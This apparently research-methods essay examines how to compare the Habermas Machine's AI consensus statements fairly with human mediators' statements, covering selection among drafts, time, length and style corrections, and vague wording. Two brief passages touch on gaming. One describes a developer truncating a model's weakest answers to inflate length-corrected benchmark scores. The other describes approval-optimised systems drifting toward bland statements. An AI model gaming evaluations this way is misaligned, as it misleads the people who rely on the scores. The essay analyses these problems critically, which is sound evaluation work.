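People might prefer a revision because they saw it last, or because they had worked on it and wanted to feel the work was worthwhile. To test this, the researchers recruited another 245 people in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques, then ranked statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. Timing and effort were therefore the same for both kinds of statement. Groups still gave higher rankings to the statements that used their critiques (coefficient 0.34, standard error 0.12), and the difference remained after the researchers controlled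 for length.

Order and effort may therefore explain some of the preference for revisions, but not all of it. If the coefficient is the log-odds of preferring the revision, it corresponds to a preference of about 58%, lower than in any of the first three sets. Some of the remaining preference may come from participants' pleasure at seeing their own comments used, which the experiment did not try to separate from an improvement in the text.

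Even the smaller effect is larger than the machine's lead over the mediators, so a comparison in which only one writer received critiques would be badly skewed. If human writers gain as much from critiques as the machine does, which nobody has tested, then adding and subtracting on the log-odds scale implies that the machine would win about 64% of judgements if only it had revised its statement, and about 48% if only the mediator had. Leaving critiques out for both, as the 2024 experiment did, avoids this problem but doesn't show which writer makes better use of them. A professional who is used to hearing objections might gain more from critiques than a language model does, or might defend the first draft.

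### Time

Equal time is harder to define than equal attempts. The machine could write many more drafts in the several minutes given to the mediators, though with diminishing returns, and the few seconds it takes would be far too short for a mediator. A better test is whether the human writers had as much time as they could use.

Weak incentives probably didn't limit the mediators' performance, since they could earn a bonus of up to roughly half their base pay, according to the article's methods summary. But it's unclear whether several minutes was enough time. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks researchers to report how long human participants had, and recommends reporting how long they spent on a typical question, because the human baseline can be artificially low if participants didn't have the chance to perform well.

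The length of the test can decide who wins. In *PaperBench* (2025), which tests whether AI systems can replicate published AI research, OpenAI's o1 model was ahead of the human experts in the early hours, but the experts overtook it after 24 hours. Writing a hundred words from five short opinions is a much smaller job, and most people would probably run out of improvements within an hour. A sensible experiment would randomly give writers five, fifteen or forty-five minutes. If the AI's lead stayed the same at all three time limits, researchers could rule out time as an explanation. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of AI research benchmarks, notes that both resources and repeated attempts affect results, and cites one benchmark that compares AI agents and experts at stated time limits.

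### Fairer comparisons

The simplest change is to compare one human statement with one of the machine's sixteen drafts, chosen at random. This would test drafting without selection, although the drafting model would still have learned from thousands of earlier ratings. The group should also see the draft that the machine would normally have submitted. Members could then rank all three statements, and the difference between the two machine drafts would show how much selection improved the machine's results against the same human mediator.

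Ranking all three also reduces the number of judgements needed. If researchers ran the two comparisons on separate groups, they would need about 4,300 judgements in each to have the conventional 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 56% from one of 53%, even if every judgement were independent. The 2024 experiment had at most 1,500 in total.

Another approach is to have the mediator write four statements and use the same reward model and election to choose one. If human drafts vary as much as the machine's, then on the invented figures above this would gain the mediator 0.41 standard deviations and cut the machine's win rate from 56% to about 53%. The gain might be smaller in practice, because one person's four drafts are likely to resemble each other and because the reward model, which was trained on reactions to machine-written statements, may be worse at predicting reactions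 to human ones.

Asking four people for one statement each would give more variety. *PaperBench* similarly uses the best of three independent expert attempts at each paper as its human baseline. But choosing among writers favours skilled writers as well as lucky drafts, so the AI would be compared with a small panel. A residents' association that can find four volunteers might want that comparison.

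To give both writers feedback, members could criticise both statements and each writer could then revise their own. Revising also gives a human writer more time and a second look, and either might improve the text even without critiques. Some human mediators should therefore revise without seeing the critiques, as one version of the machine did in the experiment with 245 people. Writing two sets of comments would lengthen a round that already takes members about fifteen minutes.

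Tessler and colleagues (2026) suggest that a mediator could also edit the machine's draft. Groups would compare the edited draft with the unedited one and with a statement a mediator wrote alone. If they preferred the edited version, the mediator would have added something the machine missed. If they had no preference, the editing might still have corrected a misreported opinion, so outside readers should check both versions against the original opinions. Researchers should also record how much each editor changed, since an editor who accepts every draft unchanged doesn't show what people can add.

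### Whether to count selection as part of the machine

One objection is that these controls handicap the machine. Tessler and colleagues say the simulated election is part of what distinguishes the Habermas Machine from an ordinary chatbot. A group that uses the system gets the selected statement in seconds and with no extra effort, so an experiment with a single random draft would not test the system that groups actually use. The machine's speed is also a benefit, especially for larger groups. Tessler and colleagues say that human mediators are competitive in groups of up to five, but that nobody could combine a hundred or a thousand opinions by hand.

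This objection is right for someone choosing between the existing machine and a volunteer with a few minutes to spare, and the 2024 comparison is close to the one they need. But that comparison doesn't show whether the model understands a group better, or writes better, than a person does. If most of the machine's lead comes from selection, a group could keep its human mediator and use the reward model to choose among that person's drafts.

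The objection also limits who can rely on the result. A council clerk who pastes residents' opinions into a general-purpose chatbot will usually get one draft, with no election and no reward model trained on how similar people reacted. The 56% was measured on a system that chose its best attempt out of sixteen, so it can't be used to predict how the clerk's single draft would do against a human mediator. That draft may still be very good, since current models are far more capable than Chinchilla.

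## Length and polish

In the 2024 experiment, the Habermas Machine's statements averaged 125.9 words (95% interval 121.4 to 130.1), about 21 words, or a fifth, more than the human mediators' average of 105 (100.2 to 108.5). The difference is enough for another sentence, which could give a reason the mediator left out or merely say that the issue is complex.

Tessler and colleagues anticipated the difference in length between human and AI statements. Over several pilot tests, they revised how they encouraged human mediators to write longer statements, and they ran further tests to check that the mediators complied. A difference remained, and length affected group members' rankings, endorsement and quality ratings.

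When the researchers controlled for length, members still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly. This result is useful because the endorsement question measures agreement directly. But the article doesn't give the size of the adjusted difference or say how the adjustment affected quality ratings or rankings. The 56% win rate comes from the rankings, so readers can't tell what it would be for statements of equal length.

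Length may also have influenced the 155 outside raters. They judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative, less illogical, and better at capturing the majority's perspective. A longer statement has more room for information, and the article doesn't mention adjusting these ratings for length.

### Padding or another member's point

An invented example shows why an adjusted figure is hard to interpret. Suppose members rate the machine's statements 0.30 points higher on a seven-point scale, and each additional word goes with a rating 0.01 points higher. The machine's 21 extra words then account for 0.21 points, and the adjustment leaves a lead of

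$$0.30 - 21 \times 0.01 = 0.09$$

The length adjustment, which attributes 70% of the advantage to length, may overcorrect. Suppose half of the extra words reported a point that the human mediator had left out, such as one member's worry about pollution. Including that point is part of a mediator's job, so the adjustment would have removed about 0.10 points of legitimate advantage, and a fair estimate of the advantage would be closer to 0.20.

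Even this assumes that padding raises ratings as much as real content does. If members ignored the padding and gave 0.02 points for each word of content, the 21 words would still add 0.21 points, all of it for content, and the right figure would be the original 0.30. If they ignored the added content and liked only the padding, the right figure would be 0.09. The regression could look the same in all three cases.

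Adjusting for length is difficult because writers affect ratings partly through how much they include. The adjustment removes the effect of whatever the extra words add, whether that is an argument the shorter statement lacks or a pleasantry.

It would help to count points as well as words. Readers who don't know who wrote a statement could list the distinct positions and reasons in the group's opinions and mark which ones the statement includes. Suppose the machine's statement covered six points in 126 words and the mediator's covered five in 105. (The point counts are invented.) Both would average 21 words per point, and the extra point would account for the machine's extra length. If both covered five, the machine would have used 21 more words for the same content, and adjusting for length would be much easier to justify.

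### Estimating the effect of length

A figure such as 0.01 points per word comes from a regression that compares the ratings of longer and shorter statements, which also differ in other ways. More careful human mediators may write longer statements, for example. The estimated effect of length would then include some of the benefit of care, and adjusting for length would reduce the machine's lead too much. The regression could also underestimate the effect of length, because divided groups may need longer statements and also give lower ratings.

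Researchers who compare chatbots have faced the same problem on a larger scale. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) set out to correct it in AlpacaEval, a test in which a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo judges which of two answers is better for each of 805 instructions. The test was easy to manipulate. When they told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, the judge preferred the detailed answers to the model's ordinary ones 64.3% of the time. When they told it to be concise while still giving all the necessary information, the judge preferred the concise answers 22.9% of the time.

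Their correction is a logistic regression. Applied to consensus statements, it would look roughly like this:

$$P(\text{machine preferred}) = \text{logistic}\left(w + \phi\,\tanh\frac{L_M - L_H}{s} + q\right)$$

Here $w$ is the difference between the two writers, $L_M$ and $L_H$ are the lengths of the machine's and the human's statements, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and $q$ allows for questions on which one writer does unusually well. The tanh function levels off, so each further word counts for less. The logistic function turns the total into a probability. To get a length-controlled win rate, researchers fit the formula to all the judgements and then calculate its prediction with the length term set to zero.

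The correction removed most of the effect of verbosity, but the detailed answers still won 51.6% of the time and the concise ones only 41.9%. The concise answers may have left out something useful, or the correction may have been incomplete. The regression results don't show which.

Dubois and colleagues also found that the correction raised the scores' correlation with Chatbot Arena's model rankings from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. The higher correlation is encouraging, but it is not independent proof that the correction isolates quality, because Chatbot Arena's voters may like long answers too.

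One weakness that Dubois and colleagues discuss could also affect comparisons with human mediators. A developer could deliberately cut off the answers a model was worst at, so that its bad answers were also its short ones. The regression would then attribute the low scores to brevity and raise the model's corrected win rate. They guard against this with a mild penalty on the length term, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first. A bored mediator could produce the same pattern unintentionally. If someone writes forty vague words, a simple regression may attribute their low rating to brevity and inflate the human side's corrected win rate.

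*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, applies a similar correction by adding length and three kinds of formatting (headings, bold text and lists) to the Bradley–Terry model that produces the site's rankings. Length had by far the largest effect. With these controls, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus rose.

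They divide the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, reasoning that 20 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) matter more to an answer of 20 tokens than to one of 500. This scale suits short texts such as consensus statements. A pair of answers with 520 and 500 tokens scores 0.02, while a pair with 40 and 20 scores 0.33. The average gap in the 2024 experiment, 125.9 words against 105, scores 0.09.

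The site, now called Arena, has extended the method since 2024. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes controls for emojis and for how positive or negative an answer sounds. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site added two more controls in May 2026, after it began counting votes from a new kind of comparison. One corrects for a tendency to favour the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage to models from the same organisation as the model the user had already been talking to.

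The changelog also records that in August 2025, Arena made an exception for models that search the web, going back to uncorrected scores as the default because it had noticed that style affected those judgements differently. The effect of style may also differ for consensus statements, so researchers would need to estimate it from judgements of consensus statements.

These corrections cannot account for a difference that nobody measured. Li and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may really be better and say that randomised trials are needed. Loading time is an easily overlooked difference. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes another ranking based on people's choices between chatbots, reports that users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because the wait suggested more thought. In an experiment with human mediators, it would be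 sensible to show both statements at the same time, even though the machine finishes minutes earlier.

### How much of the 2024 lead length could explain

Statement length has a standard deviation of about 38 words for the machine and 37 for the mediators. This is a rough estimate from the intervals that Tessler and colleagues give for average length, and it assumes those intervals treat about 300 statements from each source as independent. If the two lengths in a pair are also unrelated, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 53 words.

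In the AlpacaEval formula, the average gap of 21 words gives a value of tanh(21/53), or about 0.38. The machine's win rate of 56% is a lead of 0.24 on the log-odds scale. For a pair with the average gap, length would account for that whole lead if $\phi$ were about 0.64. At that value of $\phi$, a statement 53 words longer than an otherwise equal rival would win about 62% of judgements.

That would be a strong preference for length. In Scale AI's data, an answer won 67% of the time when it was longer by 2,000 tokens, and 20% when it was shorter by 2,000, with some of the remaining comparisons ending in ties. But 53 words is nearly half of a consensus statement, and readers may respond to proportions more than to word counts. A weaker effect is easier to believe and would still matter. If $\phi$ were 0.3, length would account for a little under half of the lead, and the machine would win about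 53% of judgements between statements of equal length. (Both values of $\phi$ are invented.)

Based on the same rough figures, the 2024 data seem to suit a regression fairly well, because the human statement was probably longer in about a third of pairs. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that length control works only if every model has produced at least some long and some short answers, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check this. If one writer's statements were always longer, the regression would have to extrapolate to estimate how that writer would do at the other's length.

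### Matching and word limits

In matching, researchers compare judgements only for pairs in which the two statements are about equally long, so they don't have to assume a formula for the effect of length. This discards most of the data. On the rough figures above, the two statements would have differed in length by at most ten words in about 14% of the pairs in the 2024 experiment, or some 40 pairs and 200 judgements. Even if those judgements were independent, the margin of error on a win rate would be about seven percentage points, more than the machine's lead over an even split.

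Matched pairs also tend to contain the longer human statements and the shorter machine ones, so they would compare the work of the more thorough mediators with the machine's briefest output. A result from these pairs may not apply to the others.

A word limit controls length before anyone writes. If both writers have to use between 100 and 110 words, word count can't explain the result, and each has to choose what to include. Tessler and colleagues instead encouraged people to write more, which is a weaker control and may work differently. People under that pressure may add sentences with little substance, which makes the statements more similar in word count but not in content.

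The choice of word limit can favour one side. A limit of sixty words favours writers who are good at cutting, while a requirement of two hundred favours those who can pad without anyone noticing. Keeping to a limit also takes a person effort, whereas the machine can generate drafts until enough of them fit. One solution is to randomly assign each question a limit of 80, 105 or 130 words and hold both writers to it. If the machine led by the same margin at all three lengths, few people would attribute its lead to length.

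A simpler method would be to wait until the mediator has finished and then ask the machine for a statement of the same length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* similarly suggests prompting chatbots for shorter or longer answers when their usual lengths don't overlap enough. Matching lengths this way would probably reduce the machine's lead by less than a regression does, because a regression gives every word the same weight, while a writer who has to cut 21 words can drop the least useful ones.

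A new experiment should therefore control length in advance, either by setting a limit or by making the AI's statement about as long as the human mediator's. For existing data, adjusting for length with regression usually makes better use of the judgements than matching statements by length. Researchers should report the adjusted result alongside the unadjusted one and a count of the points each statement covers.

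### How polish can affect other judgements

Polish is harder to control than length, partly because no single number captures it. Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025), in *From Moderation to Mediation*, used eleven measures of style to compare mediation by language models with mediation by people. The texts were messages meant to calm hostile arguments online. The models' messages were much longer and denser, with differences of about 1.5 to 1.7 standard deviations. They were also harder to read by the Flesch formula, which gives a text a lower score for long sentences and for words with many syllables:

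$$\text{reading ease} = 206.8 - 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

The human messages were easier to read than the models' messages by about two standard deviations on average. If scores on both sides follow bell curves of equal width, about 98% of the human messages were easier to read than the average model message. The human mediators also asked more questions and addressed people as "you" more often, while the models used fewer toxic words.

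These figures compare texts written under different conditions. The human messages came from an earlier dataset, so their writers were responding to different arguments, probably with different instructions. Li and colleagues also report that the human texts had a more varied vocabulary. But one of their measures divides the number of different words by the total number of words, and this ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer, so the models' longer messages may explain some of the difference.

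AI writing is not necessarily clearer than human writing. In the 2024 experiment, outside raters judged the AI's statements clearer than the mediators', but the AI had been fine-tuned on statements that people had rated highly, and its task was to summarise views, not to calm an argument. Elaborate, formal text can also seem polished without being easy to read. Researchers who suspect that polish explains a result should measure it in the statements that people compared.

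Polish might influence judgements that are supposed to be about something else, such as neutrality. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4's corrections of biased language in Wikipedia passages with Wikipedia editors' corrections of the same passages. The 147 participants, recruited online, each judged ten of 44 cases. For each case, they saw the original passage and both corrections in random order, without being told who wrote them. They chose GPT-4's version as more neutral about 70% of the time and as more fluent 61% of the time.

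GPT-4's success on neutrality is surprising, because the language models in the study were poor at recognising bias. When the researchers asked three of them, including GPT-4, whether passages were biased or neutral, the best prompt produced the right answer only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When editing, GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but it also made more changes overall. Ignoring very common words, it added or removed about 14 words per passage, while the editors added or removed about 4.

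In one case, the human editor deleted "unfortunately" from a sentence about a language spoken in Java and changed little else, while GPT-4 rephrased much of the sentence. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that such changes to grammar and style influenced the raters' choices. The amount of work may also have impressed the raters, because they saw the corrections with the changes marked.

One comparison suggests that fluency does not fully explain GPT-4's advantage on neutrality. The researchers asked GPT-4 either to correct the passage directly or to criticise it first and then correct it. The direct corrections beat the human ones on fluency 65% of the time, and the critique-first corrections did so 57% of the time. On neutrality, the figures were 70% and 69%. If people had judged neutrality mainly by fluency, the critique-first corrections should have done worse on neutrality too. However,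 they also made more changes, which could have offset their lower fluency. In some cases GPT-4 may just have been more neutral. For instance, it removed the word "gimmick" from a passage about a wrestler, while the human editor left it in.

Ashkinaze and colleagues recruited ordinary readers who had no stake in the passages and little experience of Wikipedia's rules. Members of a group may be harder to sway, because they know their own opinions and have a reason to look for them in a consensus statement. But a member rating the quality of a statement, or ranking two that are equally close to their view, could easily be influenced by the better prose.

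### Separating style from content

Randomly assigning people to read polished or plain statements isn't enough to measure the effect of polish. It makes the groups of readers comparable, but the texts may still differ in other ways. Fong and Grimmer (2021) explain this problem in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, which examines the effects of particular features within a text, such as an attack on a candidate in a political advertisement. An advertisement with an attack may also be angrier or more specific than one without, and either difference could be what moves people.

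Researchers can still estimate the effect of one feature if they make further assumptions. One assumption, described in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018), is that any unmeasured feature that affects readers is unrelated to the measured ones. This is unlikely to hold for consensus statements. A mediator who writes well has often thought clearly too, so the polished statements would probably represent the group better even without the polish.

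Adjusting for a list of numbers that a program generates to capture everything about each statement may also adjust for the feature under study. If the numbers distinguish polished statements from plain ones, no plain statements will match the polished ones. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) addresses this kind of representation and argues that one of the conditions for a valid estimate is especially easy to violate with text.

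Rewriting the same statement in two styles avoids much of this, because the content stays the same by design. The experiment needs four versions of the statements for each question: the human mediator's content in a plain style and in a polished one, and the AI's content in the same two styles. These are invented average ratings on a seven-point scale:

| | Plain style | Polished style |
|---|---|---|
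| Human mediator's content | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| AI's content | 4.7 | 5.0 |

An ordinary comparison sets a plain human statement, which scores 4.6, against a polished AI statement, which scores 5.0, for a raw gap of 0.4 points. Polish adds 0.3 points in either row of the table, and the AI's content adds 0.1 in either column. Polish therefore accounts for three quarters of the AI's apparent advantage in this example.

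These figures are easy to interpret because polish adds the same amount to both writers' content. If the polished human statements had averaged 4.7 instead, with the other three averages unchanged, polish would add 0.1 points to the human content and 0.3 to the AI's. Style would then account for a quarter of the gap if measured on the human content and three quarters if measured on the AI's. In that case researchers should report all four averages, because any single division of the gap would be arbitrary.

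Detecting the content effect takes far more data than detecting the style effect. If individual ratings are independent and have a standard deviation of 1.5 points (also invented), researchers need about 400 ratings of each style for an 80% chance of detecting the style effect of 0.3 points. For the same chance of detecting the content effect of 0.1 points, they need about 3,500 ratings of each writer's content. A smaller study could easily find a clear effect of style and no significant effect of content, and readers might wrongly conclude that the AI's content was no better.

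Group members should not rate two versions of the same statement, since they would notice the repetition and might judge the differences in wording. Each member could rate one version of the mediator's statement and one version of the AI's, with the style of each chosen at random. All four versions would then get ratings from the people whose opinions they are meant to represent.

### When rewriting changes the meaning

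The design works only if rewriting leaves the content unchanged, and the Wikipedia study shows how easily rewriting can change it. One passage described a clinic that "can treat" many types of health conditions. The human editor changed this to "treats", which strengthens the claim. One of GPT-4's two versions used "claims to treat", which casts doubt on the claim, and the other described the clinic only as providing services. In another passage, GPT-4 replaced "noted" before a photographer's name with a longer phrase about how widely people recognised his work, which kept the praise the edit was meant to remove.

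A small change in wording can affect who agrees with a consensus statement. If a group writes that current speed limits are appropriate and a rewriter makes them "broadly appropriate", a member who wants some limits lowered may now agree. The experiment would record this as an effect of polish, although the softer wording caused it.

Because people have to accept or reject a consensus statement, researchers can check for such changes by showing readers the original and the rewrite side by side and asking whether someone could reasonably sign one and refuse to sign the other. If several readers think so, the researchers have to redo the rewrite. A few rewrites should contain deliberate changes, such as "where practicable" added to a demand for stricter enforcement. Readers who miss these are not checking carefully enough to catch accidental changes. The mediators can also read the polished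 versions of their own statements and say whether they still mean the same thing.

Automatic measures of similarity are a weaker check. Using one, Ashkinaze and colleagues found that GPT-4's changes were fairly close in meaning to the editors', even though the paper's examples include the clinic. The score for a whole passage may barely change when one or two words do, and those words may decide whether someone agrees.

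Rewriting can also do damage unrelated to style, for example by making a statement vaguer or more awkward. The same rewriter, whether a person or a model, should therefore produce both the plain and the polished version of every statement, so that any damage affects all four versions about equally. Members should ideally also rate some of the untouched originals. If the plain rewrite of a mediator's statement scores about as well as the original, the rewriting probably did little harm.

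The rewriter also needs a word limit, or an effect of length will be mistaken for an effect of polish. In the Wikipedia study, when GPT-4 criticised a passage before correcting it, its corrections averaged 33.5 words, compared with 27.5 for the human editors' corrections.

Even a careful experiment of this kind measures the effect of one rewriter's idea of polish. The rewriter may correct the grammar, improve the order of the sentences and make the tone warmer all at once, so the experiment can't show which of these changes members liked. That doesn't matter for most purposes, but measuring the effect of tone alone would require versions that differ only in tone.

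### Clear writing as part of a mediator's job

One might object that an experiment like this removes something the AI deserves credit for. Part of a mediator's job is to write a text that everyone in the group can understand. On this view, a comparison of mediators should no more remove the effect of style than a comparison of newsreaders should remove the effect of pronunciation.

This is a good argument for reporting the unadjusted result, but a weaker one for replacing a human volunteer with the AI, because polish is the part of the AI's advantage that is easiest to get elsewhere. In the invented table, polishing raises the human mediator's statement from 4.6 to 4.9, only 0.1 points behind the AI's. A volunteer can have a friend or an ordinary chatbot polish the statement and still decide which positions and reasons go into it.

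The argument also conflates clarity with polish. Clear writing helps members see what they would be agreeing to, which may sometimes lower their endorsement. An assured, pleasant tone can raise endorsement without helping anyone understand the text. To distinguish these effects, researchers could ask members who have read a statement what adopting it would commit the group to. If the polished versions produce more correct answers as well as higher ratings, the AI's better prose helps members understand the statement, which is part of a mediator's job. If they raise only the ratings, a group has less reason to count the prose in the AI's favour.

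## Hedging and vague wording

A group of five that is divided over speed limits might be given any of these invented statements:

| Kind of statement | Example |
|---|---|
| Fair record | Three of us want a 20 mph limit on residential streets because of the danger to children. Two of us think the present limits are right and would rather see the police enforce them. We have not settled this. |
| Specific compromise | The limit outside schools should drop from 30 to 20 mph during school hours. All other limits should stay as they are. |
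| Vague statement | Speed limits should keep everyone safe while respecting the needs of drivers. |

All three statements sound balanced, and all five members might endorse any of them. The record doesn't commit anyone to a policy, but a reader can check whether it matches the members' opinions. The compromise settles what happens outside schools. The vague statement doesn't report the members' opinions or settle a policy, so a council that adopted it could replace every speed sign in town or none of them.

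Counting hedging words doesn't separate the informative record, which covers two sides at length, from the vague statement, which says almost nothing but whose only hedging word is "while".

### Why training for approval can favour vague drafts

Tessler and colleagues designed the Habermas Machine to maximise the group's approval. Any definite proposal gives somebody a reason to disagree, whereas members can read their own views into a vague phrase. Whether the system selects a vague draft over a definite one depends partly on how it combines members' predicted reactions.

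Suppose the five members would rate a draft proposing 20 mph on all residential streets 7, 7, 6, 2 and 2 out of 7, and would each give the vague draft a 5. A system that picks the highest average would choose the vague draft, which averages 5 against 4.8 for the 20 mph draft. A system that considers only the least satisfied member would also choose it, because its lowest rating is 5 rather than 2. Bakker and colleagues explored rules of both kinds in 2022. The election in the 2024 system would instead choose the 20 mph draft, by three votes to two. It can therefore protect a definite position that most members hold, even when the others rate it poorly.

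The election gives no such protection when no definite position has a majority. Suppose two members want 20 mph on residential streets, two want speed cameras and unchanged limits, and one wants higher limits on main roads. Each member ranks their own policy first and the vague draft second. The vague draft then beats each of the first two policies by three votes to two and the third by four to one, so it wins although it is nobody's first choice.

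Larger groups usually hold more positions, so this could happen to them more often. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues warned that extending their procedure to large groups and optimising for endorsement might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They had found the machine's statements informative in small groups, but said this might not hold in much larger and more diverse ones.

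They suggest dividing a large group into smaller ones. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would find common ground at each table, then among tables in clusters of ten, then among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level to see where a specific proposal had dropped out, but each additional round of merging could also drop one.

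Training a model for approval doesn't always make its statements vague. The machine's drafting model learned from statements with high quality ratings, and people may rate vague ones poorly. The 2022 model's statement on speed limits was fairly definite, since it called for stricter enforcement.

The 2024 experiment doesn't settle whether the machine's statements were more hedged than the human mediators'. Tessler and colleagues report that outside raters found the machine's statements more informative and saw no significant difference in how polarising the two sets were. Neither result suggests that the machine won by being bland. However, a statement can be a fair and very informative record of a group's views without committing the group to a position. If the human statements sounded more like one person's opinion, the machine's may have been more impartial or just less definite. None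 of the judgements listed in the article concerns what a statement would commit the group to.

### People also turn to vague wording

Human writers are also tempted to hedge or write vaguely when they are rewarded for popularity, as the 2024 mediators were. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, asked 44 university students to write policies on the minimum wage and on whether companies should favour domestic job applicants. After each draft, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 predicted how strongly each of 90 previously interviewed people would support it, and the student could then revise. The students whose proposals got the most support received a $50 bonus. Some students could hear recordings of the interviewees explaining their experiences and reasons, while a control group saw only each draft's predicted support.

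Predicted support rose from about 50% to between 70% and 75% in both conditions. One control student described making a statement neutral by "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning". Another student, who had access to the recordings, concluded that "the less you say, it seems better". Vagueness can make a text longer or shorter, so holding word count constant does not remove it.

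Ravi and colleagues scored the policies with a rubric that keeps quality separate from popularity. Specificity runs from 0 to 3. "Hiring should be fair to everyone" scores 0, "Minimum wage should be raised" scores 1, and raising it to $15 scores 2. A score of 3 requires several linked details, such as an $18 wage with a tax to fund it and stipends for small businesses. The rubric also gives up to 2 points for justification and 1 for acknowledging other perspectives. For any genuine policy proposal, the overall score is

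$$Q = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{S}{3} + \frac{J}{2} + P\right)$$

where $S$ is specificity, $J$ is justification and $P$ is acknowledgement of other perspectives. The rubric notes that a statement such as "the wage should be fair" may have high support but a low score. By this formula it would get zero.

Students who could hear the reasons averaged 0.46 overall, compared with 0.35 for the control group (p = 0.053), although predicted support was about the same. Specificity was also nearly equal, at 1.68 and 1.57, so the control group does not seem to have made up for weaker policies by making them vaguer. The clear difference was in acknowledging other perspectives, which averaged 0.59 and 0.31.

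No one voted on these policies either. The model's predictions agreed with the interviewees' stated positions on the two original proposals 82% of the time, but that doesn't show how well it predicts reactions to small changes in wording. The study is good evidence that people try vague wording to win support, but much weaker evidence that this succeeds.

The overall score can also rank a vague statement above a specific one. "The limit on residential streets should be 20 mph" gets 2 for specificity and no other points, for a total of 0.22. The vague statement about safety and the needs of drivers gets 0 for specificity, but it earns the full point on perspectives because it mentions competing concerns, for a total of 0.33. A comparison of AI and human statements should therefore report specificity separately.

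### Asking for one clear stance

Developers can also tell a model not to hedge. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, built a system that produces a set of statements within a total word limit, each representing a different part of a population. For each group of people with similar opinions, they prompt GPT-4o to write "a short, strong opinion that reflects a single, clear stance". They also tell it to give a very high level of detail, not to list several viewpoints and to stay within a maximum number of words. A tight word limit probably helps, since it leaves little room for a second position.

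Boehmer and colleagues also changed how their system chooses among drafts. They had noticed that language models, when predicting how much someone would agree with a statement, tended to rate short, generic ones more favourably. They therefore had the model give each statement two scores from 1 to 6, one for agreement ($A$) and one for how many of the person's specific details it included ($S$). In their experiments, the final score was

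$$A - \frac{6 - S}{5}$$

In an invented example, a vague draft scores 5.5 for agreement and 1 for specificity, and a detailed draft scores 5 for both. The penalty lowers the vague draft's score to 4.5 and the detailed draft's to 4.8, so the detailed draft now ranks higher. A system like the Habermas Machine could use a similar penalty. It would discourage generic text but not indecision, because a statement that fairly recorded everyone's views in detail, without choosing between them, would also score well.

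The instruction to take one stance didn't always work. In one test, Boehmer and colleagues used 80 reviews of a contraceptive pill, with ratings spread evenly from 1 to 10. A version of the system without word limits produced five statements, each of which had to represent sixteen reviewers. Two of the five called the pill "a mixed bag". The full system produced shorter statements for groups of varying sizes, and most took a side, for example by saying that the pill works well once the early side effects settle. Because the word limits and the groups both changed, the test doesn't show which change led more statements to take a side.

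Taking one stance is also easier when the people represented already agree. If a group is split over speed limits, telling the model to take one stance might lead it to side with the majority, which would make its statement clearer but less fair. Researchers who try this should ask for a single position that both sides could accept and give the human mediators the same instruction.

### Evidence from elections

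Political scientists have studied a similar question, whether voters punish candidates for being unclear. In survey experiments, Tomz and Van Houweling (*The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, 2009) found that ambiguity did not put voters off on average and might even attract them.

Later work suggests that the effect of ambiguity depends on what competitors offer. Nasr (2023), in *Varieties of Ambiguity*, found that ambiguity helped a party when no competitor offered a popular policy, but hurt it when a competitor explicitly agreed with the voter. Simas, in *Medicare for All, Some, or None?*, tested a real case, Kamala Harris's unclear position on healthcare before the 2020 US presidential election. Her ambiguity gave her little or no advantage over two of her main Democratic rivals, and among some participants it hurt her against one of them, Elizabeth Warren.

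If group members behave like Nasr's voters, they would tend to prefer a vague AI statement to a human mediator's statement that proposes something they dislike, but prefer the mediator's statement when it proposes what they want. The AI's win rate would then depend on how often the mediators took a definite position and whose position it was. For example, if a mediator wrote down their own opinion, members who disagreed with it would tend to prefer a vague AI statement.

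Stating a preference also takes almost no effort. Krupnikov and Ryan (2017), in *Choice vs. Action*, criticise earlier research on ambiguity for treating the choice of a candidate as equivalent to acting on that choice. Endorsing a consensus statement on a seven-point scale is similarly easy, so researchers could ask members whether they would sign the statement with their own names and have it sent to their local council. Some people who agree with a vague statement might not bother.

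*Ambiguous Platforms and Correlated Preferences* models elections in which candidates far from the centre can win in a polarised society by leaving their policies unclear, because they then appeal to voters at both ends. Once elected, they carry out policies that the majority opposes. A vague consensus statement could have a similar result if the group hands it to an official with strong views on speed limits, who could then claim the whole group's support for nearly anything.

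These experiments are only a rough guide to consensus statements, because voters often know other things about the person or party they are choosing, while group members see two short texts from writers they know nothing about.

### When it is reasonable to leave things open

People can have good reasons to endorse a statement that doesn't settle the question. After one exchange of written opinions, a divided group may have no agreement to report, and a compromise would be the writer's invention. Members can use an accurate record of their views to see where they stand and to start the next discussion. Tessler and colleagues define common ground as a pool of shared information that a group accepts and can use in later proposals, so a group can find it without settling its disagreement.

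Statements can also leave out reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorized agreements" for cases in which people accept an outcome without agreeing on why it is right. One member may want a 20 mph limit outside schools to protect children, and another because slower traffic is quieter. Both can accept a statement that sets the limit without giving reasons, and a mediator who insisted on a shared justification might lose the agreement.

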